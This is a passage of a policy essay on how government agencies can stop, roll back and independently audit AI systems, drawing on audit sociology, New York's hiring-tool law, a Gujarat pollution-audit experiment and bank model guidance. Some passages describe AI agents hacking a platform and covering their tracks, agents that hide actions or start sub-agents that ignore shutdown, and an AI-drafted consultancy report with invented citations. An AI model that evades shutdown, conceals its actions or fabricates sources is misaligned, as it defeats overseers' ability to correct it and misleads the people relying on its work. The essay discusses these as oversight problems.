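The model also assumes that the person who can switch the system off is the one who gains or loses from its decisions. In government, when a caseworker approves a wrongful suspension, the claimant loses the rent money. If every suspension counts towards her office's savings target, the caseworker may approve them all. The system would then be deferring to her perfectly, but the public would be no better off than with no review.

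### Stopping a system and carrying on without it

An agency can correct an AI system if it has a shutdown control that a named official may use, a fallback service with trained staff, a way to restore an earlier version, a way to find and reopen past decisions, and a contract that binds the vendor. These requirements involve staffing and procurement as much as software.

US federal agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that fails to meet minimum requirements, but someone still has to give the order. If the order needs approval from a committee that meets monthly, a faulty system can run for weeks after the agency learns of the fault. Officials also have an incentive to let the system run, because stopping it creates a backlog they have to explain within a week, whereas they may not have to explain a delay until the next audit. An agency can counter this incentive by deciding in advance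 what will trigger a stop, such as caseworkers overturning more than 5% of a random sample of the system's refusals.

The agency also has to decide what "stopped" means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI system constructing a building should halt its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby. A benefits system raises the same difficulty. Claimants could still get their advances if DWP switched off its fraud model, but nobody would get any money if an agency switched off software that calculates everyone's monthly payment. Fraud flags already sent to other databases also stay there after a system stops, unless someone removes them.

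The value of being able to stop an AI system depends on how well the agency can do the work without it. For example, an agency that decides 200,000 housing benefit claims a year might have employed 100 caseworkers before it bought an AI system, and kept only 20 afterward. If it stopped the system for three months, 50,000 claims would arrive. At their old rate of 2,000 claims a year each, the caseworkers would decide 10,000, leaving 40,000 people waiting. Hiring would help only slowly, because new staff would have to learn the rules from people who may have left. The remaining 20 may also be out of practice if they have spent years approving the system's suggestions.

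An agency without a fallback can have a sound reason to keep running a system that it knows does more harm than good. In the off-switch example, switching off had a value of 0. If switching off instead leaves thousands of people without a decision, its value might be −5, and then running the system unchecked, at −2, is the better choice.

### Undoing what the system did

To restore an earlier version of a system, an agency needs the old model and the cut-offs, instructions and guidance that went with it. The old version must also be able to read current data. The agency should test the combination before relying on it, because the earlier version may have the same fault, or a security hole that the later one closed.

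Stopping the system or restoring an earlier version does not help people it has already refused. Suppose the imaginary agency finds that a faulty version ran for six months and decided 100,000 claims. Its 20 caseworkers would need two and a half years to reopen them all, doing nothing else. If the audit trail shows that the fault could have affected only 6,000 self-employed claimants, they would need about eight weeks. DWP's search for underpaid carers is closer to having to reopen every claim. By its own estimates, it may have to check nearly eight files for each person affected.

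An agency could instead wait for people to complain, which is much cheaper. But someone who doesn't know that a model contributed to the refusal of her claim has no particular reason to suspect an error, and people who gave up on a claim may be the hardest to reach. The agency also needs the legal power to change old decisions and the money to pay arrears.

### Suppliers and budgets

The vendor may control much of what makes a system correctable. In hosted services, Microsoft manages the computing infrastructure, the environments for training models and the platforms that host applications. A government customer gains security and upkeep that it might struggle to provide itself, but it can return to an earlier version of the model only for as long as the supplier keeps it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard that now separates the responsibilities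 of developers from those of deployers, but a claimant's dispute is with the agency however a vendor divides those responsibilities.

An agency needs to settle the terms for correcting a system in its vendor contract, before anything goes wrong. At a minimum, the contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes, keep earlier versions available for a stated period, suspend the system on request without charging a penalty, hand over logs, and help identify affected decisions. It should also give auditors access. Even good terms are hard to enforce if the agency can't leave the contract. If replacing the vendor would take two years and the agency has no staff to cover the gap, both sides know the agency can't credibly threaten to cancel.

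Budget decisions can rule out correction before a system goes live. The imaginary agency cut 80 posts at £40,000 each, saving £3.2 million a year, and the finance ministry may well have taken that money out of the agency's budget when it approved the project. To stop the system, the agency would have to find £3.2 million it no longer has, and its managers would have to admit the savings were not real. Australia's government likewise counted on savings from Robodebt, its unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

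DWP's advances model looks easy to correct by comparison, because its savings are small and caseworkers still decide every flagged case. DWP had little to lose by pausing it but kept it running, so an agency that can correct a system may still not do so.

### What developers promise

Developers have begun to write corrigibility into their rules. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models on 14 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they finish the task. IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) adds that models may not conceal their actions or expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate work to must also honour shutdown instructions. The rule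 on delegated agents closely matches the fourth requirement that Soares and colleagues set in 2015.

Microsoft opened a draft of the code to six weeks of public comment and plans to use the final version to guide its models from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, so an agency that runs another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud can't rely on it.

The danger has begun to appear in practice. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the incident "a warning shot". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control as a risk for which the company assesses its most advanced models, and defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

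A rule against resisting shutdown is not evidence that a model will obey it. Soares and colleagues' criticism of penalties applies here, because training could teach a model to avoid only the kinds of resistance that its trainers thought of. An agency can at least test the behaviour by ordering a shutdown in the middle of a realistic task and checking from outside the model that everything has stopped.

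### A compliant model and a capable agency

Microsoft's draft requires models to accept shutdown by "authorised people", but only the agency using a model can decide who those people are. Even a model that always accepts an authorised shutdown will run indefinitely if nobody at the agency has the authority to order one, or if the person who does is unwilling to deal with the resulting backlog. Shutting the model down also doesn't reopen any past refusals.

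An agency with good staff, records and contracts can still fail to correct an AI agent that works against it. If the agent hides some of its actions, the audit trail will be incomplete and caseworkers will reopen too few decisions. If it has started other agents that ignore an order to stop, restoring an earlier version will leave them running. The agency can limit the damage by keeping control of the accounts and permissions that its agents use. For example, it can withdraw an agent's access to the payments system without the agent's cooperation, provided that the agent can't restore the access itself.

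## How does an audit become a formality?

Formal compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without the checking or change that its drafters wanted. An agency can keep complete logs and be able to switch its system off, yet still do nothing about an audit's findings. This can happen through ordinary neglect, without a cover-up, because several people handle a fault between its discovery and repair, and any of them can fail to act on it.

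### How the losses multiply

Suppose that auditors detect a fault with probability 0.8 and report it plainly with probability 0.9. Someone with authority reads the report with probability 0.5 and acts on it with probability 0.5, and someone else verifies the fix with probability 0.6. (The numbers are illustrative.) The chance that all of this happens is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.108$$

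So about 11% of faults are fixed and the fix is confirmed. The agency fixes another 7% without anyone confirming it. Detecting every fault would raise the 11% to only 13.5%, while increasing the chance that someone with authority reads the report to 90% would raise it to 19%.

Multiplying the chances together treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose half of all agencies are diligent, with a 0.9 chance of reading a report and a 0.9 chance of acting on it, and the other half are careless, with a 0.1 chance of each. The averages are still 0.5, but the share of faults fixed and confirmed is now 35% in the diligent agencies and less than half a percent in the careless ones, or 18% overall.

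Dependence can also shrink the gain from more readers. If a new law makes reluctant officials read reports, and they act on only a tenth of what they read, then raising readership to 0.9 gives 12.5%, less than perfect detection would. So it matters why officials don't read audits, or don't act on the ones they read. Sociologists and accounting scholars studied this long before anyone audited AI.

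### Keeping the structure away from the work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals have many formal offices, plans and procedures that hardly affect daily work because legislators, funders and the public expect to see them. Organisations depend on the confidence of these groups, who seldom see the work itself. Following every procedure would disrupt the work, and some procedures contradict each other. Managers therefore let daily work depart from the formal procedures, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They let staff use their own judgement, assume that staff act in good faith, and avoid inspections that might show otherwise.

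A benefits agency could easily decouple an AI review board from its decisions about models. It could appoint respected members, publish the board's terms of reference, and still let project teams launch models between meetings. Everyone involved may sincerely believe in the board. An outsider could test for decoupling by looking for launches the board delayed or cut-offs the agency changed on the board's advice. If such cases turned up regularly, Meyer and Rowan's account would be wrong about that agency.

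Decoupling can also end. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously had little effect on classrooms. Teachers experienced this new link between the rules and their work as turmoil. An agency that starts taking its own AI policy seriously should probably expect some turmoil too.

### Checking the controls

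In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British accounting professor, tried to explain why auditing had spread so fast through British public life. Governments wanted assurance about hospitals, schools and universities that they did not manage directly. Auditors couldn't examine all that work, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. The auditors' opinion reassured people, but they could hardly tell a careful audit from an empty one, because nobody had a good independent measure of an audit's quality. Power calls such audits rituals of verification. When one failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

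Audits of social media companies under the EU's Digital Services Act are a recent example. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods can establish that a control exists and works as documented on the day of the visit, but they work less well on a recommendation algorithm, which reacts to each user.

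TikTok tells users why it shows them a video. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirms only that the explanations appear would miss that some are false. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm does. They also mention the risk that auditors come to depend on the companies that pay them.

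Power's theory is difficult to refute because it allows for two kinds of failure. An audit may leave the work unchanged, or it may reshape the work around whatever auditors can check. Almost any result fits the theory unless someone defines a successful audit in advance. Clear evidence against it would be auditors who test outcomes directly, often report failure, and bring about improvements that the organisation would not have made anyway. The National Audit Office meets part of that description. It has qualified its opinion on DWP's accounts for 38 years in a row, which is hardly reassurance, even if the department has grown used to it.

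Other accounting scholars have questioned how far the theory extends. *In Search of the Audit Society* (Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Christopher Humphrey, 2000) questions whether one idea of audit can cover the mixture of inspection, review and performance measurement found in British health care, policing and schools. The same caution applies to AI, where people use "audit" for anything from a spreadsheet of ratios to months of testing.

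### When the regulator accepts the symbol

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, explained how hollow structures can come to satisfy the law. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how employers responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Personnel specialists and lawyers spread these as good practice. In time, judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, so the regulated organisations had in effect defined compliance themselves.

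In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues later tested the last step by coding 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked. The theory would be doubtful if judges and regulators routinely examined outcomes and not just policies, or if employers with the structures discriminated much less than employers without them.

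Something close to Edelman's last step may be happening with forensic software. Government laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to calculate how strongly a DNA mixture points to a particular person. A US standard, ASB 018, sets out how laboratories should validate the software before using it in casework. Jin and colleagues read the five validation reports they could find in a public repository, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They concluded that all five could pass as compliant but fell short of the standard's purpose.

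The standard is meant to find the limits within which a laboratory can trust the software, but none of the five reports set such limits based on the failures it recorded. Two laboratories gave the software the true number of people in each DNA mixture when they tested it, although in real cases an analyst has to estimate that number. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. That report also contained wrong results. It claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do.

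Jin and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. In the federal case *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's output. In two others, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had validated. Validation can therefore protect a defendant, but only if the laboratory states a range that the defence can hold it to.

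The study shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Jin and colleagues resolved ambiguities in the laboratories' favour, only one of the five reports claims to follow ASB 018, and three predate it. They also didn't measure whether the reports made judges more trusting. That would require comparing rulings, or asking judges to assess the same evidence with and without a claim of compliance. If the claim made no difference, the main objection to weak audits would fail, and the remaining one would be that they waste money.

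### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, not government AI. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it, so the law is a good test of what happens when a public body has to read other people's audits.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor has to calculate, for each sex, race and ethnicity category,

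$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6, well below the 0.8 that US discrimination cases often use as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 lets the employer post the 0.6 and keep using the tool, because it imposes no duty when an audit finds a disparity, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Other discrimination law still applies. A good ratio doesn't prove much either, since a tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1.

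*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The bias tests themselves are standard enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software from their auditing firm that does this.

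Employers also decide whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the interview is therefore not covered. The research institute Data & Society objected in *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed rules defined the tools too narrowly. Government agencies can sometimes avoid their own AI duties similarly, by reclassifying a system.

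For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, since many may use no such tool or may have decided that theirs is exempt. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is complying, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to post.

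### An audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors interviewed officials, examined complaint records, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and repeated the department's own review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one problem in its review, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and the posting of the audits.

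Nobody had yet investigated these potential violations. But even if half of them turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none.

DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of procedures that have no connection to the work. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. That could also explain the shallow reviews, without any theory of ritual, but it explains less well why the reviewers did not consult the technology office,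 which had already helped the department write the rules.

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints in the whole period. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper, and a system that depends on complaints can't work well if most of them don't get through.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. It declined to take the steps most likely to show whether non-compliance is widespread: researching why complaints were so rare, setting up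 a process for finding violations that nobody complains about, and fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and the law firm advises its clients to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes make serious enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the evidence so far concerns capacity and intentions. Penalties, or a second review of the same 32 companies, would be evidence of results.

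A council bill from May 2026 would add an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would receive complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties. A better complaints portal may not bring in many more complaints if applicants still don't know that a tool has scored them.

The city has been slow with its own AI too. In November 2025 the council passed a package that creates an oversight office, minimum standards and a public directory for city systems (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025). In August 2026 the State Comptroller reported that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on its use of AI and still relied on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026).

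### What paperwork can build

Even formal compliance has some value. A reporting duty creates a job, and whoever holds it may come to care about the work. Staff learn which data they lack, and they leave documents that other people can use later. For example, Public Law Project could obtain DWP's fairness analysis only because DWP had written it.

The best evidence comes from Edelman's own field. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which diversity measures preceded an increase in women and Black people in management at 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Training and performance evaluations for managers did little by themselves. The broadest gains followed when employers made somebody responsible for diversity, through affirmative action plans, committees or dedicated staff, and training worked better at those employers too. The study is observational,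 so the gains may reflect more committed employers choosing those measures. Such plans, committees and staff are much the same structures that Edelman described as symbolic, though she allowed that the people who staff them can make them effective. For an AI audit, this suggests that a named official with time to follow up findings would do more than another training course.

New York's posting rule has already produced some scrutiny. The department chose the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by the American Civil Liberties Union and by Cornell University, where the student survey originated. The state auditors then used that review to judge the department, and their report prompted the council bill. None of this could have happened if employers had not been required to publish anything. But the scrutiny has had little effect on the employers. In its reply to the audit, the department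 said only that it might look at some of the 17 potential violations.

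## Does it matter who chooses and pays the validator?

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act require some companies to get audits, and those companies choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The same worry applies to any validator, meaning the person, office or firm that checks a system or its evidence before or during use. This worry is hard to test because usually nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. Four economists addressed that problem in India by measuring the same factories' pollution twice.

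### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

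By the time Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the scheme, nobody involved trusted it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the readings. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry had even asked the court to scrap the audits because the board didn't follow them up. (It lost.)

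The economists and the board took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later, at the same spot and with the same methods.
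4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The repeat readings also gave the researchers a measure of false reporting. Near the end of the second year they sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules too, without warning the auditors there. They then compared

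$$\text{false compliance} = \text{share of auditors' readings within the legal limit} - \text{share of repeat readings within it}$$

Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a repeat reading proves little. But honest readings should be higher than the repeat readings about as often as they are lower, and the auditors' readings tended to be lower. Under the old rules, about 85% of auditors' readings were within the limit, compared with 56% of the repeat readings. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

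Under the new rules, the gap shrank from 29 points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher fees alone don't explain it either. The economists estimated that taking the measurements instead of skipping them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, so an auditor who started doing the work would, on average, have earned slightly less.

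About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. This result is less solid than the one on reporting. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, since capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

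The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or disconnected the plant's power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. So more accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked severe penalties.

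The experiment tested the four changes as a package, and the sample was too small to separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped at treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results cover only two years, and that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

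The board approved a version of the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. India has therefore adopted one part of a successful package nationwide, without evidence that this part works alone.

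### What carries over to AI

The same incentive problem applies to AI audits. An agency or vendor that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to become known as lenient. Repeat checks could be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change between visits, but a second auditor with the same log and model version can recompute exactly the same figure.

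A repeat check deters shortcuts only if it can show that the first auditor was wrong. Suppose an auditor saves an amount $G$ by cutting corners, the chance of a repeat check is $p$, and the chance that the check exposes the shortcut is $d$. Cutting corners stops paying when the auditor's loss on exposure, $L$, satisfies

$$L > \frac{G}{p \times d}$$

If the shortcut saves £20,000, the chance of a check is 20%, as in Gujarat, and a check always exposes the shortcut, the loss from being caught has to exceed £100,000 to outweigh the saving. If a check exposes only half of the shortcuts, the loss has to exceed £200,000.

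$d$ is fairly high for pollution, because everyone agrees what a milligram per cubic metre is, but it may be close to zero for fairness. DWP's advances model met one common definition of fairness for foreign nationals and failed DWP's own definition, so two auditors could have reached opposite but defensible conclusions from the same data. No realistic penalty can make up for a $d$ that low. Whoever orders the audit has to set the measure, the groups and the threshold before the auditor starts.

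This lets others check the auditor's figure, but the measure itself can still be poor, like New York's impact ratio. Paying auditors to match the repeat check could also discourage them from reporting harms that the prescribed measure leaves out.

Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, with 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer firms may be able to examine an AI agent that works across several government databases, and each would need time to learn the system. For audits like that, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than one year.

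Who runs the central pool also matters. The pollution board didn't own the factories, but an agency that pays for an audit of its own AI is both the customer and the subject. A finance ministry could hold the money instead, although it may be counting on savings from the system. A national auditor or a parliamentary committee would have less reason to want a good result.

### Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare penalties

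Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to find out whether the framework's IT system was working as intended. Deloitte had to check the system against policy and business rules, and according to a letter from the Department of Finance, the job included an in-depth review of the code's structure. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and DEWR published the final report in July 2025.

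Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report credited his colleagues with things they hadn't written. Accounting Times counts more than a dozen such fabrications. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) lists three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment among the errors. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI to write the report. In late September DEWR replaced the report on its website with a corrected version. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) attributes the replacement to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". RealKM found that the new version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

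Deloitte returned the last instalment of its fee. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* gives the amount as A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, citing finance officials at a Senate hearing. The same officials said they had learned of the errors from the media.

None of this shows that the findings were wrong. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* reports that Deloitte had found defects in the system and rules that were hard to trace back to legislation. A defect in the code remains even if a footnote about welfare policy is fake. Business Now's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* quotes both Deloitte and DEWR as saying that the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations.

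Still, those assurances come from the firm that wrote the report and the department that bought it. Rudge could check the references, but he needed the code to repeat the code review. The invented court quotation is more troubling than the missing academic papers because part of the review examined how the system's rules related to the law. DEWR (2025) itself told Deloitte in writing that the errors risked undermining the report's "substance and credibility".

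The case looks more like the skipped measurements than the flattery in Gujarat, because Deloitte told its client that the client's system had faults. Someone took a shortcut, the customer didn't notice, and the error was found only because an outsider checked the work for free. If a client has a 20% chance of catching such a shortcut, a refund of A$97,587 deters only shortcuts that save less than about A$19,500. The embarrassment probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did, but a firm can expect such publicity only when someone like Rudge happens to read the report. DEWR could have held back part of the fee until a second expert had repeated a random sample of Deloitte's tests.

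### Effective challenge

American banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money they might lose, and people inside the bank often check them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known by its number SR 11-7, that told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". By this it meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on three conditions:

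- *Incentives:* the validator has a reason to look for faults.
- *Competence:* the validator can recognise them.
- *Influence:* the people responsible for the model have to take the validator seriously.

A validator can easily have two of these without the third. Auditors in Gujarat were trained to measure pollution but were better off if they didn't find any. DWP's governance board can act on a fairness problem, but its department has a savings target to meet. Rudge had the expertise to recognise the fabrications and good reason to expose them, but his only influence came from the press.

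On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but lists its conditions as expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change. Incentives are no longer on that list, although the guidance mentions misaligned incentives elsewhere. This is a loss because a validator who is independent of the developers may still have no reason to work hard, and the jump in reported pollution when Gujarat's bonus began suggests that having such a reason matters.

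The new guidance is also explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A model risk executive quoted in *Risk.net*'s *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* complained that "nobody knows what to do". One of the largest industry groups had lobbied to scrap the old guidance, while model risk managers wanted to keep it. That split would make sense if the old guidance had given validators some of their influence inside the bank.

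Government agencies can adopt the three conditions even for the kinds of AI that the new guidance leaves out, since none of the conditions depends on the type of model. Bank managers also have some reason to want criticism, because relying on a bad model may lose the bank money. That motive is harder to reproduce in government, where a benefits agency that wrongly refuses people may save money, at least until they appeal.

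### Agency staff, hired firms, public auditors and peer reviewers

Measured against the three conditions, the main ways of appointing a validator compare roughly as follows.

| Validator | Incentives | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Weak if the agency needs the system to succeed | Know the system well, may lack AI skills | Direct access to managers |
| Firm that the agency hires | Weak if the firm wants more work | Can assemble specialists quickly | Depends on the contract |
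| Firm that an outside body assigns and pays | Stronger, especially with repeat checks | The same specialists | Depends on who gets the report |
| National auditor | Strong, with no client to keep | Must compete for scarce AI experts | Public reports, but no power to order changes |
| Peer reviewer in Canada | Mixed, because the department chooses | Often high | Advice before launch |

Two arguments for hiring a firm are skill and speed. Deloitte signed its contract on 23 December and dated its first statement of assurance 18 June, less than six months later. A department that had to recruit its own code reviewers might not have finished hiring by then. A firm that works for many clients may also recognise a fault it has seen elsewhere.

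All twelve countries in EUROSAI's parallel audit reported a shortage of AI experts. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and covered more than 92 questions on nine topics. This finding is about the countries rather than their audit offices, but the offices have to recruit from the same people. Not every office could get an answer to every question, so the details are less certain than the overall pattern.

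In the parallel audit, EUROSAI also warns that governments struggle to retain people in important oversight roles, which can deepen their dependence on outside providers. The more an agency contracts out, the fewer people it has who can tell whether a firm did the work properly, so hiring an auditor is not enough on its own. A hired auditor also needs criteria. All the countries audited had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines for its use. Without guidelines, the agency and its auditor have to decide between themselves what counts as a pass.

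Defenders of hired firms can argue, with some justification, that a big firm won't risk its reputation for one client. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also argue that recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight, even in markets with only a few large firms. A firm may also want to please the agency in the hope of selling it other services. Since the same firms in Gujarat behaved differently under different rules, the best response may be to keep using firms but not let the agency choose them.

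For some systems even that may be too little. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, the risks were poorly understood, and checks were expensive or required sensitive information. Private auditors did most of the auditing where there were many routine checks, as with radio devices. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar split for companies that develop advanced AI, with public bodies testing the most dangerous capabilities and private firms auditing matters such as governance. They estimate that public auditors in a jurisdiction like the US could need hundreds of staff.

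By this reasoning, a private firm could check whether an agency keeps its logs for the required period, while a public auditor should examine a fraud model that uses sensitive data on a million claimants and has no agreed measure of fairness. But Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing without measuring how well it works, and they assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the risks. The public auditors they describe also mostly examine private companies. When the subject is a government agency, a public auditor isn't automatically independent, because the same government may control the auditor's budget or have the power to dismiss them. The US president dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

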